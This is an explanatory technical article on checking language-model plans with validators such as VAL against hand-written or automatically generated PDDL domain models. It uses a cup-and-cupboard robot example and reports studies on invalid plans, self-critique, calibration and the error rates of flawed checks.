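# Checking language-model plans against automatically generated world models

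## Background: plans, domain models and how a plan is checked

In artificial intelligence, a plan is a sequence of actions meant to lead from a given starting state to a goal. Given a request in ordinary English and a list of actions a robot can perform, a large language model returns a plan within seconds. The plan may read well but fail when the robot carries it out, often because a step needs a condition that no earlier step brought about. One remedy is to simulate the plan before the robot acts.

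A simulation needs a world model, which is anything that predicts the next state from a state and an action. The world models that matter for this remedy are symbolic, meaning they consist of explicit rules that a person can read and a program can run. Experts have traditionally written these rules by hand, but language models can now write them from text, and learning algorithms can extract them from records of past behaviour. This makes a check easier to set up but adds a new source of error, since a plan can fit a model that misdescribes the world. Even a correct rejection helps only if a person or program then produces a better plan.

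### Planning problems and domain models

The most basic planning formalism is the classical planning problem, which consists of a set of objects, an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is a list of facts that hold, such as "the cup is in the cupboard", and any fact missing from the list counts as false. The goal is also a list of facts, and a state satisfies it if all of them hold, whatever else is true.

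Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, write such a problem as a triple ⟨D, I, G⟩: a domain D, an initial state I and a goal G. The domain, or domain model, is the part that stays the same from one task to the next. It describes which actions exist, when each can be done and what each changes. An action *a* has preconditions, pre(*a*), which must hold before anyone can do it. Its add effects, add(*a*), are the facts it makes true, and its delete effects, del(*a*), are the facts it makes false. If the preconditions hold in a state *s*, the next state follows from a rule that Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, state in one line:

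s′ = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Applying an action removes the deleted facts, adds the new ones and leaves all others unchanged. Leaving the others unchanged saves a lot of writing, because nobody has to specify, for example, that opening a cupboard leaves the table where it was.

As an example, a one-armed robot stands at a table, and the goal is to move a cup from a closed cupboard to the table. The robot has four actions.

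| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| go from *x* to *y* | robot at *x* | robot at *y* | robot at *x* |
| open *c* | robot at *c*, hand empty | *c* open | none |
| take *i* from *c* | robot at *c*, *c* open, *i* in *c*, hand empty | holding *i* | *i* in *c*, hand empty |
| put *i* on *s* | robot at *s*, holding *i* | *i* on *s*, hand empty | holding *i* |

The second row includes an empty hand because the robot has only one arm and, unlike a person, can't open a door while holding a plate. Guan and colleagues mention two real one-armed robots, Fetch and Spot, which have many physical constraints of this kind that people rarely have to think about.

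The standard notation for domain models is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. In PDDL the third row of the table looks like this:

```
(:action take
  :parameters (?i - item ?c - container)
  :precondition (and (at ?c) (is-open ?c)
                     (in ?i ?c) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?i)
               (not (in ?i ?c))
               (not (hand-empty))))
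```

The names with question marks are variables. Replacing them with objects, here the cup and the cupboard, gives a "grounded" action that the robot could attempt. The word "not" in the effect marks a delete effect. Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025) explain in *LLMs as Planning Modelers* that a PDDL task comes in two files. The domain file contains the facts and actions that can occur, and the problem file contains the objects, the initial state and the goal. The initial state of the cup problem has only three facts: `(at table)`, `(in cup cupboard)` and `(hand-empty)`. The cupboard is closed because `(is-open cupboard)` isn't among them.

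### Stepping through the plan

Suppose a language model is asked to plan how to move a cup from a closed cupboard to a table, and it proposes four steps: go to the cupboard, take the cup, go to the table, and put the cup on the table. Most people would give a friend the same instructions, and the friend would open the cupboard door without being told.

A validator is a program that steps through a plan in a domain model and reports the first unmet precondition or unmet goal. The usual one is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, originally developed for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. The underlying procedure is short. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, define it recursively, and with the goal test folded in, their definition comes to this:

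- An empty plan is valid from state *s* if the goal holds in *s*.
- A plan that starts with action *a* is valid from *s* if pre(*a*) holds in *s* and the rest of the plan is valid from (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

The validator starts with the first of the four steps, "go to the cupboard", and looks up one fact, that the robot is at the table. This fact is true, so the validator deletes it and adds the fact that the robot is at the cupboard. For "take the cup", it looks up four facts. The robot is at the cupboard, the cup is in the cupboard and the hand is empty, but the cupboard isn't open, so the plan fails at its second step and the check ends.

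The validator stops at the first action that can't be done. Kumar and Cohen (2026) explain in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* that the state after such an action is undefined. If the validator skipped the failed "take" and continued, it would also report that the robot has nothing to put on the table. That would be true, but it is a consequence of the closed cupboard and not a separate mistake.

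How much VAL prints depends on its settings. With no options it reports only that the plan failed. A verbose mode identifies the failed action, and a further option adds what Howey and colleagues call plan repair advice. Verma and colleagues reproduce such logs for a block-stacking task, and in the same format the cup plan gives:

```
Checking next happening (time 1)
Deleting (at table)
Adding (at cupboard)
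Checking next happening (time 2)
Plan failed because of unsatisfied precondition in:
(take cup cupboard)
Plan failed to execute
Plan Repair Advice:
(take cup cupboard) has an unsatisfied precondition at time 2
(Set (is-open cupboard) to true)
```

The advice leaves out the three preconditions of "take" that did hold, which is useful when an action has a dozen of them. It gives a condition to bring about but not the action that should do so. Choosing the action is easy here because only one action in the domain opens anything. But if the robot had arrived holding a plate, the repair would have to include putting it down, because opening needs an empty hand. Putting the plate down needs a surface, and reaching one may need another trip. Howey and colleagues concede that constructing a repair is, in the worst case, as hard as planning from scratch.

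With the missing step added, the plan passes.

| Step | Facts looked up | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | | robot at table, cup in cupboard, hand empty |
| go to cupboard | robot at table | robot at cupboard, cup in cupboard, hand empty |
| open cupboard | robot at cupboard, hand empty | robot at cupboard, cup in cupboard, hand empty, cupboard open |
| take cup | robot at cupboard, cupboard open, cup in cupboard, hand empty | robot at cupboard, cupboard open, holding cup |
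| go to table | robot at cupboard | robot at table, cupboard open, holding cup |
| put cup on table | robot at table, holding cup | robot at table, cupboard open, cup on table, hand empty |

After the last action, VAL prints "Plan executed successfully - checking goal", confirms that the cup is on the table and prints "Plan valid". If the language model had left out the final "put", every remaining action would still have executed, but the plan would have failed the goal check. The documentation of *VAL.js*, a JavaScript wrapper around VAL, shows the message for this case as "Goal not achieved", followed by the fact that still has to become true.

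Some authors use "valid" more loosely than VAL does. Kumar and Cohen call a plan "valid" if it breaks no rule and "successful" if it also reaches the goal. In their test of moving between two rooms on an eight-by-eight grid, the model DeepSeek V3, with voting over five attempts, broke no rule in 59% of cases and reached the goal in 45%.

This kind of bookkeeping goes wrong more often than people tend to think when no program does it. Verma and colleagues trained a language model on explanations of good and bad plans in Blocksworld, a textbook domain in which a hand stacks blocks. Their sample explanation for one bad plan ends with what it presents as the correct sequence: pick up *a*, stack it on *b*, pick up *b*, stack it on *c*. The third action fails because *a* is now on *b*, and the hand can only pick up a block with nothing on top. The goal was a tower with *a* on *b* and *b* on *c*,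 so *b* has to be stacked on *c* before *a* is stacked on *b*.

### What the verdict depends on

VAL reports whether a plan is valid, with no score or threshold, and its verdict is exact relative to the model it is given. If the initial state and action rules are right, a valid plan is logically guaranteed to reach the goal. In *Plan Simulator*, a thread on the mailing list of the planning program Fast Downward, Robert Goldman replied to Schwartz (2025) that this kind of simulation assumes a static environment, perfect action models and complete information. Somebody who shuts the cupboard while the robot is reaching for it violates the first assumption. A wrong action rule violates the second, and stepping through the plan will not reveal the error, however carefully it is done.

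Whether a plan is valid depends just as much on the goal. The corrected plan leaves the cupboard open, and VAL accepts it because the goal doesn't require the cupboard to be closed. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for household robots that would reject this plan, because it requires the robot to close whatever it opened and to switch off dangerous appliances. Its model covers nine actions, with preconditions that include the robot being near the object, its gripper being in the right state and any container around the object being open, so it would also catch the original mistake with the cup. Both verdicts on the five-step plan are correct because the two checks use different specifications.

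Calling the check "exact" also assumes that the validator has no bugs, and VAL has had some. Abdulaziz and Lammich found that it could treat different facts as the same. A precondition about the objects OA and OB would pass if the state contained the same predicate about O and AOB, because both pairs form the string "OAOB" when joined. They used this bug to construct invalid plans that VAL accepted. VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans containing an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 instances from past competitions. Their own validator has a machine-checked proof that it accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well-formed and the plan is valid, though the proof doesn't cover the code that reads the input files. VAL's faults are narrow, and the standard competition problems did not expose the wrong acceptances. For someone checking a robot's errands, an error in the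 domain model is much more likely to cause trouble than a bug in VAL.

### Who writes the model

The domain model is normally written by a specialist who knows PDDL and has learned enough about a particular kitchen, warehouse or spacecraft to describe it. Tantakoun and colleagues call the reliance on such expertise a major bottleneck. In *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, Lin, Grastien and Bercher note that designing a planning domain is difficult, and they work on tools that correct a domain when it contradicts a plan known to be good.

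Domain models are hard to get right partly because they contain so many preconditions and effects. The four actions in the cup example have 18, and the three domains used by Guan and colleagues have more than 400 across 41 actions. Many of these entries describe things that people never put into words, such as the fact that a hand holding a cup is no longer empty. If the "take" action lacks that delete effect, the model allows the one-armed robot to carry any number of cups. A syntax check won't catch the omission, because the file is still correct PDDL. A course page at Linköping University lists errors for students to look for, including wrong preconditions, effects that change the state incorrectly, wrong types, missing objects and missing facts in the initial state. It also suggests simplifying the task to locate the error, for example by testing whether the planner can get the helicopter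 to location 3 without having to move any crates.

Real domains also contain quantities that change over time. TU Dortmund's *Plan Validation*, a VAL report from 2006, tracks the charge of what appears to be a battery through a night and a day. The charge falls from 45 to about 20 before the daytime supply raises it above 99. VAL recalculates the charge at every step from an equation that someone had to supply.

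Researchers therefore want to generate the model automatically, mainly from text or from traces, which are records of states and actions from past executions. A language model can write the preconditions and effects from a description of the actions or from what it learned in training. An algorithm can infer them from traces by finding what was always true before an action and what changed after it. The generated model can be a PDDL domain or a code world model, which is an ordinary program with functions that return the legal actions and the next state. PDDL restricts what a modeller can express, but any standard planner or validator can use the file. A program can express almost anything, but it needs its own checker. Writing one is little work for a simple world, and Kumar and Cohen used small simulators to check moves in their grids and mazes.

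### Checking a plan and searching for one

A planner, a program that searches for a valid plan, can use the same domain model. Finding a plan is much harder than checking one. To check the five-step cup plan, a validator looks up ten preconditions and one goal fact. To find that plan by brute force, a program would have to search among the 3,125 five-step sequences of the five available grounded actions (two trips, one "open", one "take" and one "put"), only one of which works.

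Planners do much better than brute force, but each additional fact doubles the number of possible states. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, as Verma and colleagues note, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. The work of checking a plan grows only in proportion to its length and the number of conditions in it.

A planner that searches forward from the initial state is, in a sense, already checking its plan, since it tests preconditions and applies effects as it goes, as Goldman points out in the same mailing-list thread. Some systems still run a separate check afterwards. The robot system in *LOGIV* (2026) uses Fast Downward to find a plan and then passes it to VAL. If VAL finds a fault, it returns the location and the reason, and the planner rules out that sequence and looks for another. Because the domain stays the same throughout, this check can catch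 faults in the planner but not in the domain.

Guan and colleagues tried both a classical planner, whose plans are valid by construction, and a language model that proposes plans itself. They see flexibility as the language model's advantage. A user may say "heat the potato first before mashing it", or ask for the fork before the plate. A language model can simply follow such a request, whereas a classical planner needs extra facts in the domain to keep track of the order. Guan and colleagues also found that feedback from the validator improved the language model's plans considerably on average, but the results still depended on how well the model could plan.

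## Confident errors: failing plans presented as finished

A confident error is a failing plan that the language model presents as finished, without refusing or stating any doubt. The four-step plan that sent the robot to a closed cupboard is an example. It looked like a working plan and came with no warning, so a busy reader might well have passed it on to the robot. "Confident" describes the answer as the user receives it, not what goes on inside the model.

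Refusals and time-outs are obvious to the user. In a refusal, the model answers that it has no plan or that none exists. In a time-out, it reaches a limit on time or output before it has written a complete plan. Both waste time, but the robot doesn't act. A confident error is a failing plan presented as finished, so it reaches the robot unless somebody checks it first.

A latent failure is a step that runs without an error but ruins the goal, such as chopping salad on a board that has just held raw chicken. The closed cupboard stops the robot, but here the robot can finish the salad and serve it. "Latent failure" describes how a plan fails, while "confident error" describes how the model presents it, so both terms can apply to the same plan. VAL can catch the dirty board only if the domain model includes contamination.

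### How well current models plan

The best language models can now solve simple planning tasks, though studies from 2022 to 2024 mostly found that language models failed at them. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each model received the PDDL files and had one attempt per task, without tools, and VAL checked the plans. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, the best of three classical planners, solved 234 with half an hour and 8 GiB of memory per task.

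Many of these tasks are large. The Blocksworld ones have up to 477 blocks, and GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator. Progress has also been fast. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. Models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro probably solve more than 245.

Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners and 44 about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 30 and 23. But Gemini solved only 16 tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with 31 for the planner. A model's success in one domain is therefore weak evidence that its plans in another are correct.

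Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 tasks unsolved and Scorpion Maidu 126. When a classical planner like Scorpion Maidu fails, it returns nothing, because it is built to return only valid plans, but a language model may instead return a plan that doesn't work. Corrêa and colleagues count a task as solved if VAL accepts the plan, and they don't report how many of the failures were invalid plans and how many were missing ones. They ask the model for only a plan and don't tell it what to write if it can't find one, which probably makes invalid plans more common. But when the tasks used meaningless names, Gemini's reasoning sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and a run cut off there could end without a plan.

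If all 115 failures were invalid plans, a user without a validator would receive a broken plan for 32% of the tasks, but the real figure could be anywhere below that. The split between invalid and missing plans matters much less to a user with VAL and a correct domain file, because VAL rejects invalid plans and the user has no plan in either case.

### Failing without refusing

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, did count refusals, though for a much weaker model, the open-weight Qwen 2.5-72B. They took 40 Blocksworld tasks that a search program could solve in at most ten steps and replaced a growing share of the names of facts and actions with meaningless ones, so "stack" might become "act3". The preconditions and effects stayed the same, so every valid plan remained valid once its names were changed to match.

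| Names replaced | Valid plans | Failing plans | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 13 | 0 |
| 25% | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 15 | 0 |
| 50% | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 21 | 0 |
| 75% | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 25 | 0 |
| 100% | 16 of 40 (40.0%) | 24 | 0 |

The number of failing plans almost doubled, and the model output an answer every time. The additional failures came from malformed actions and actions with unmet preconditions, both of which a validator catches.

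The zero in the last column shows that the model presented every failure as a finished plan, but not that it would have labelled those plans correct if asked. Debnath and colleagues told the model to print `NO_PLAN` if a problem was unsolvable, and they counted that answer or an empty one as a refusal. But all 40 problems had solutions, so `NO_PLAN` would have been wrong every time, and the prompt included no way to mark a plan as doubtful.

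The size of the drop is also uncertain. With 40 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals run from 52% to 80% for the original names and from 26% to 55% for the fully renamed version. In a separate test, the same model solved 30% of 40 tasks with ordinary names and 35% of 40 with meaningless ones. The two sets contained different tasks, so the paired experiment is better evidence about the effect of names, but Debnath and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal.

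Larger tests support the result of the paired experiment. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all names with random strings, the number of tasks solved fell from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 205 to 152 for GPT-5, but only from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In four of the eight domains, Gemini often recognised the original domain despite the new names, for example identifying the box-pushing game Sokoban from its grid. In the other four, it lost just seven tasks in total. Unfamiliar names therefore seem to be a smaller problem for the best models than for Qwen.

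When asked, Qwen could estimate how difficult a task was. After seeing 20 worked examples from other domains, it rated tasks from 0 to 100, and its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the length of the shortest plan. The plans themselves do not include this information. Even accurate difficulty ratings do not show whether Qwen can solve a task. The ratings were most accurate in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages, where Qwen solved none of the 40 tasks it attempted.

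### Steps that run and still ruin the goal

Blocksworld has no latent failures, because the domain file lists everything that matters, but kitchens have many. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built a symbolic kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects from recipes on two how-to websites, and had six models plan 100 dishes in it. GPT-5.4 drafted most of this world model's preconditions, effects and object properties, and the researchers then reviewed and corrected them.

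The program that runs the plans tests preconditions as VAL does, and it also tracks changes that no precondition mentions. For example, when raw meat touches a cutting board, the board becomes contaminated, and so does the next food that touches it. The program reports a latent failure if that food is still contaminated at the end of the plan. It also checks for uncooked or unwashed food and for appliances left on.

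Lu and colleagues report how many plans failed in any way and how many had an immediate failure, meaning a step that can't be done. The difference is the number of plans whose steps could all be done but whose result was still bad.

| Model | Plans with a step that can't be done | Plans with a latent failure | Plans with latent failures only | Plans without failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 56 | 13 | 13 |
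| Gemini 3 Flash | 66 | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 29 | 4 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96 | 48 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 52 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 46 | 0 | 1 |

A validator that checked only preconditions would have passed 26 of GPT-5.4's plans and 34 of Gemini 3 Flash's, and half of each group (13 and 17) contained a latent failure. It would still have been worth running because it would have stopped most of the bad plans, but its approval would have been little evidence that the dinner was safe.

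Contamination through contact was the most common kind of latent failure. Plans also omitted steps that recipes rarely mention, such as washing a dirty egg before cracking it, and left the oven on after the food was done. Some of these failures are easy to fix, but depending on the model, 20% to 45% of plans contained at least one that no later step could undo.

These figures probably understate what the models could do. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort, and Llama and Qwen ran with their thinking mode off. The task was also harder in one respect than the competition domains, because the basic prompt listed the rules for actions but did not mention food safety. A human cook would be expected to know about raw chicken, so the test is fair for a household robot. But it measures common sense as well as planning, so the result of 17 clean plans out of 100 is not directly comparable with Gemini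 3.1 Pro's 245 out of 360.

The counts of failures per plan need more careful interpretation than the shares in the table. When an action's precondition is unmet, VAL would stop, but the kitchen program records the failure, applies the action's effects anyway and continues. Some of the later failures it records therefore occur in states that no robot could have reached.

Lu and colleagues also tried ReAct, a method in which the model receives an update from the kitchen after every step and can change course. GPT-5.4's immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98, and the number of clean plans fell from 13 to 10. The updates reported blocked steps but not contamination, and the extra steps GPT-5.4 took to get around a blockage gave it more chances to contaminate something.

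### Problems that have no solution

Any complete plan for an impossible task is an error. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, used such tasks to test o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. They made 100 Blocksworld tasks impossible by adding one requirement to each goal, for example so that block *c* had to be on *d* and *d* also had to be on *c*.

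o1-preview correctly identified 27% of the unsolvable tasks. It returned an empty plan without explanation for 19% and wrote out a full plan that could not work for the other 54%. When the names were replaced with random strings, it recognised 16% as unsolvable and wrote full plans for 79%. It was right on 97.8% of ordinary solvable tasks of the same size, so a user who had learned to trust it on those would have had little reason to suspect the failing plans.

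Some of the wrong answers came with arguments. In one case o1-preview counted a goal as met because it had been true at some point during the plan, though not at the end. In another it treated *a* as being on *c* because *a* was on *b* and *b* was on *c*. Such an argument might persuade a hurried reader, but it doesn't affect VAL's result, because VAL checks whether the fact holds in the final state.

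The o1-preview model recognized impossible tasks better than earlier models, which had almost never called a problem impossible, rightly or wrongly. But it also wrongly called 11.5% of 600 solvable tasks with random names impossible. A model can avoid confident errors by refusing more often, but some of those refusals will be mistakes, so the rates of confident errors and mistaken refusals need to be reported together.

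The instruction was to give a plan and nothing else, which may have discouraged the right answer, that no plan exists. o1-preview is also an old model now. The large gains that Corrêa and colleagues measured are in finding plans, and they don't show how often current models identify tasks that have none. A validator would reject all the impossible plans, but it can't prove a task impossible, because rejecting one plan doesn't rule out the others. Proving it requires a planner that can rule out every possible sequence of actions.

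### Models that check their own plans

A separate domain model would be less necessary if language models could reliably find their own mistakes. They might, since checking a plan takes far less work than finding one. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested this on 100 Blocksworld tasks. GPT-4 wrote a plan, and a second call to GPT-4 judged it and explained any fault. These steps repeated until the second call approved a plan or 15 rounds had passed. The researchers then compared the last verdict with VAL's.

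| | Valid according to VAL | Invalid according to VAL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 accepted | 54 | 38 |
| GPT-4 rejected | 1 | 7 |

GPT-4 approved 92 plans, of which 38 (41%) were wrong. The loop solved 55 tasks when GPT-4 checked the plans and 88 when VAL checked them, compared with 40 for a single attempt.

The loop's design makes GPT-4 look like a worse judge than it was. The loop ended at the first approval, so a model that kept writing bad plans had a new chance each round to get one approved. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured single verdicts on 500 Blocksworld plans. GPT-4 accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans (18.6%) and rejected 24 of 155 valid ones (15.5%). If each round had an independent 18.6% chance of accepting a bad plan, the chance of accepting at least one would be 56% after four rounds and 95% after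 15. Real rounds are not independent, but the calculation illustrates how quickly a moderate error rate compounds when a loop repeats until a plan is approved.

On renamed Blocksworld, GPT-4 made the opposite mistake, rejecting 100 of 103 valid plans. The loop solved none of the tasks, while a single attempt solved 4%. Self-critique also lowered scores on an arithmetic puzzle and on colouring the points of a graph. Stechly and colleagues found that the written critiques were often wrong about whether a precondition held, which a validator checks directly.

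GPT-4's record is a poor guide to the best current models. A model that writes valid plans of several hundred steps must track the state far better than GPT-4 did, and newer results are more favourable to self-checking. In one of the kitchen experiments, each model revised its own draft once with the help of a checklist, a method known as Self-Refine. The number of plans with any failure fell from 87 to 65 for GPT-5.4 and from 89 to 56 for Claude Opus 4.6.

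The weaker models gained little. The number of Gemini 3 Flash's plans with a failure fell from 83 to 73, but its average number of failures per plan rose from 2.47 to 3.01. For DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, the number of plans with a failure changed by at most one. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models don't reason well enough to criticise their own work.

Checking each step before writing it down worked better than reviewing a finished draft. Lu and her co-authors call this method counterfactual foresight. With it, the number of failing plans fell to 46 for GPT-5.4, 48 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 74 for DeepSeek. But GPT-5.4 ran at high reasoning effort here and at low effort in the baseline, and Claude had extended thinking on, so some of the gain may come from more computation.

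The prompts for both methods also gave the model knowledge that the baseline lacked, by telling it to watch for hazards such as touching ready-to-eat food with unwashed hands. When GPT-5.4 received only the safety questions, its latent failures halved, from 1.11 to 0.55 per plan. With only the instructions for tracking the state, latent failures barely changed, at 1.13, though immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.69. GPT-5.4 seems to have been able to check for contamination quite well once it was told that contamination mattered. A person who writes these safety questions is doing part of the work of writing a domain model.

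This kind of self-checking returns another plan without indicating whether it works. After counterfactual foresight, 46 of GPT-5.4's 100 plans still had a failure, and nothing distinguished them from the other 54. There were fewer confident errors, but a user still needed another way to find them.

### Whether stated confidence would help

One way to spot a failing plan would be to ask the model how likely the plan is to work. Such estimates are informative on other tasks. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to attach probabilities to their answers on six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. Higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy, but the models were overconfident on average, with 88% confidence and 79% accuracy.

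Overconfidence was greatest on hard questions. In one set, the models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was close enough. When "close enough" meant within a year, their estimates averaged 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. On easy questions, the models tended to be underconfident. Reasoning models were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models on this set. Their confidence averaged 53.5% and their score was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the chat models.

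None of these questions involved a plan, and the planning studies rarely record anything comparable. Corrêa and colleagues and Debnath and colleagues told their models to output only the plan, and the prompts for o1-preview did the same. Lu and colleagues asked for a numbered list of actions. GPT-4 judged its own plans, but only with a yes or no. A model that follows such instructions cannot express doubt in its answer, so some of the apparent confidence in these experiments comes from the format the researchers chose.

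These results don't include stated probabilities, so we can't tell whether a model would have given a failing plan 95% confidence or 40%. With those probabilities, a robot's owner could send every plan below some threshold to a person and let the others through. The results on question answering suggest that this would catch some bad plans but would be least reliable on hard tasks, where plans fail most often, and that reasoning models might do better. Testing either guess would take little more than asking the model in the prompt how likely its plan is to work, then checking the same plan with VAL.

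## What a verdict means when the model itself may be wrong

VAL's verdict is exact relative to the domain model, but the robot's owner wants to know whether the plan will work in the real kitchen. A domain model written by a language model can differ a good deal from that kitchen. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from English into PDDL had the right meaning. A validator will still run on most of the incorrect translations, but it will be checking the plan against a description of a slightly different kitchen.

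A wrong model can cause a check to accept a plan that fails in the world (a false acceptance) or reject a plan that would have worked (a false rejection). Lin et al.'s *Told You That Will Not Work* labels the plans instead of the errors, calling a plan "negative" if it is valid in the flawed domain but infeasible in the true one, and "positive" if the reverse holds.

### Which flaw causes which error

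A domain model can have six kinds of flaw, since a precondition, an add effect or a delete effect can each be missing or wrongly included. In a domain like the cup example, where preconditions and goals only ever require facts to be true, each kind of flaw can cause only one of the two errors.

| Flaw | Example | What the check does | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | "take" doesn't need an open cupboard | passes the four-step plan that never opens the cupboard | false acceptance |
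| Extra add effect | going to the cupboard also opens it | passes the same plan | false acceptance |
| Missing delete effect | after "go", the robot is still at its old place too | passes a plan that puts the cup on the table without going back there | false acceptance |
| Extra precondition | "go" needs an empty hand | rejects the correct five-step plan at the trip back | false rejection |
| Missing add effect | "open" doesn't make the cupboard open | rejects the correct plan at "take" | false rejection |
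| Extra delete effect | after "open", the hand is no longer empty | rejects the correct plan at "take" | false rejection |

The flaws in the top half loosen the model and those in the bottom half tighten it. To see why a loosened model never rejects a good plan, take any plan that works in the world and run it in both. Let *s* be the set of facts true in the world at some point in the plan, and *t* the set of facts true in the loosened model at the same point. By induction, *t* always contains everything in *s*:

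- At the start, *s* and *t* are the same.
- Suppose *t* contains everything in *s*, and the next action is *a*. The world allows *a*, so all its real preconditions are in *s* and therefore in *t*. The loosened model requires the same preconditions or fewer, so it allows *a* as well.
- After *a*, the world contains the real add effects, and the loosened model has all of those. The world also contains whatever was in *s* and survived the real delete effects. Those facts were in *t* too, and they survive there because the loosened model deletes nothing that the world doesn't.
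- At the end, every goal fact is in *s*, so it is in *t*, and the check passes the plan.

Any mistake a loosened model makes is therefore a false acceptance. The same proof works for a tightened model with the roles exchanged. The world is now the looser of the two, so every plan the model accepts also works in the world, and the only possible mistake is a false rejection.

The result applies to the problem file too. An initial state that wrongly lists the cupboard as open loosens the check, as does a goal that omits a fact. The result also helps with debugging, because there must be a tightening flaw somewhere if the check rejects a plan that is known to work, and a loosening flaw if it accepts one that is known not to. Lin et al. automate the search for these flaws by looking for the best set of changes that makes every known positive plan valid and every known negative plan invalid.

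Some tightening flaws disable an action completely. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) describes an algorithm that removes unwanted plans by editing the domain. One of its edits makes an action's own effect a precondition for that action. In the kitchen, a cupboard would have to be open before the robot could open it. If no other action opens cupboards, this edit is equivalent to deleting the effect.

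A generated model may well contain both kinds of flaw, and one can hide the other. If "open" lacks its effect, every plan for the cup fails the check, and somebody would soon notice. But if "take" also lacks its precondition, the correct five-step plan passes again, and so does the bad four-step one. A model can also be built to err on one side. In *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, Aineto and Scala (2024) learn a pessimistic model whose plans always work and an optimistic one that never rules out a working plan.

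The rule fails when an action can require a fact to be false. Suppose the open cupboard door blocks the robot's way, so "go" requires the cupboard not to be open, and the robot has a "close" action that nudges the door shut. If "close" lacks its delete effect, the model's state still lists the cupboard as open afterwards, so the check falsely rejects the trip to the table. The proof relied on extra facts in *t* being harmless, but here one blocks an action. A goal that requires the cupboard not to be open causes the same problem.

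A modeller can repair the rule by adding a separate fact, "cupboard closed", and requiring that instead. The faulty "close" action then lacks both a delete effect for "open" and an add effect for "closed", and the missing add effect causes the rejection.

### How much a rejection is worth

Interpreting a check's verdict requires knowing both how often the check errs and what share of the plans it checks are good. Suppose a check accepts 10% of bad plans and rejects 5% of good ones (both figures are invented), and three planners of different quality each submit 2,000 plans.

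| Good plans submitted | Good plans rejected | Bad plans rejected | Bad plans accepted | Rejections that are right | Accepted plans that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 (60%) | 60 | 720 | 80 | 92% | 93% |
| 1,900 (95%) | 95 | 90 | 10 | 49% | 99.4% |
| 1,980 (99%) | 99 | 18 | 2 | 15% | 99.9% |

The check is the same in every row. With the best planner there are hardly any bad plans left to catch, but there are more good plans to reject by mistake. In general, if a share *g* of plans is good, and the check accepts a share *a* of bad plans and rejects a share *r* of good ones, then the share of rejections that are right is

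(1 − a)(1 − g) / [(1 − a)(1 − g) + r·g]

With the invented figures, this drops below one half once about 94.7% of plans are good. Some planners already exceed that share in some domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the spanner tasks of Corrêa and colleagues, so any plan that a flawed domain model rejected there would have been a good one.

For a planner that is right 95% of the time, the check would have to reject only 0.4% of good plans, instead of 5%, for its rejections to be as trustworthy as they were when the planner was right 60% of the time. The original check is still useful, because it cuts the share of bad plans among those that reach the robot from 5% to about 0.6%. But it also stops 95 good plans for every 90 bad ones it catches. That is a good trade-off if a bad plan means food poisoning and a rejection means asking a person to take a look. It is a worse one if every rejection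 makes the planner rewrite its plan, since more than half of the rewritten plans had nothing wrong with them.

Error rates for real generated checks can be much higher than 10% and 5%. The best data come from software, where language models often write tests for code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from a specification alone. Depending on the model, only 30% to 56% of the suites passed a correct program written by a human, and the suites failed 13% to 84% of wrong programs. Fable 5's suites passed the correct program 56% of the time and failed just 13% of the wrong ones. If these rates are accurate, a program that failed such a suite would be more likely to be correct than one that passed. But the 13% comes from only seven repositories, and its confidence interval runs from 1% to 29%.

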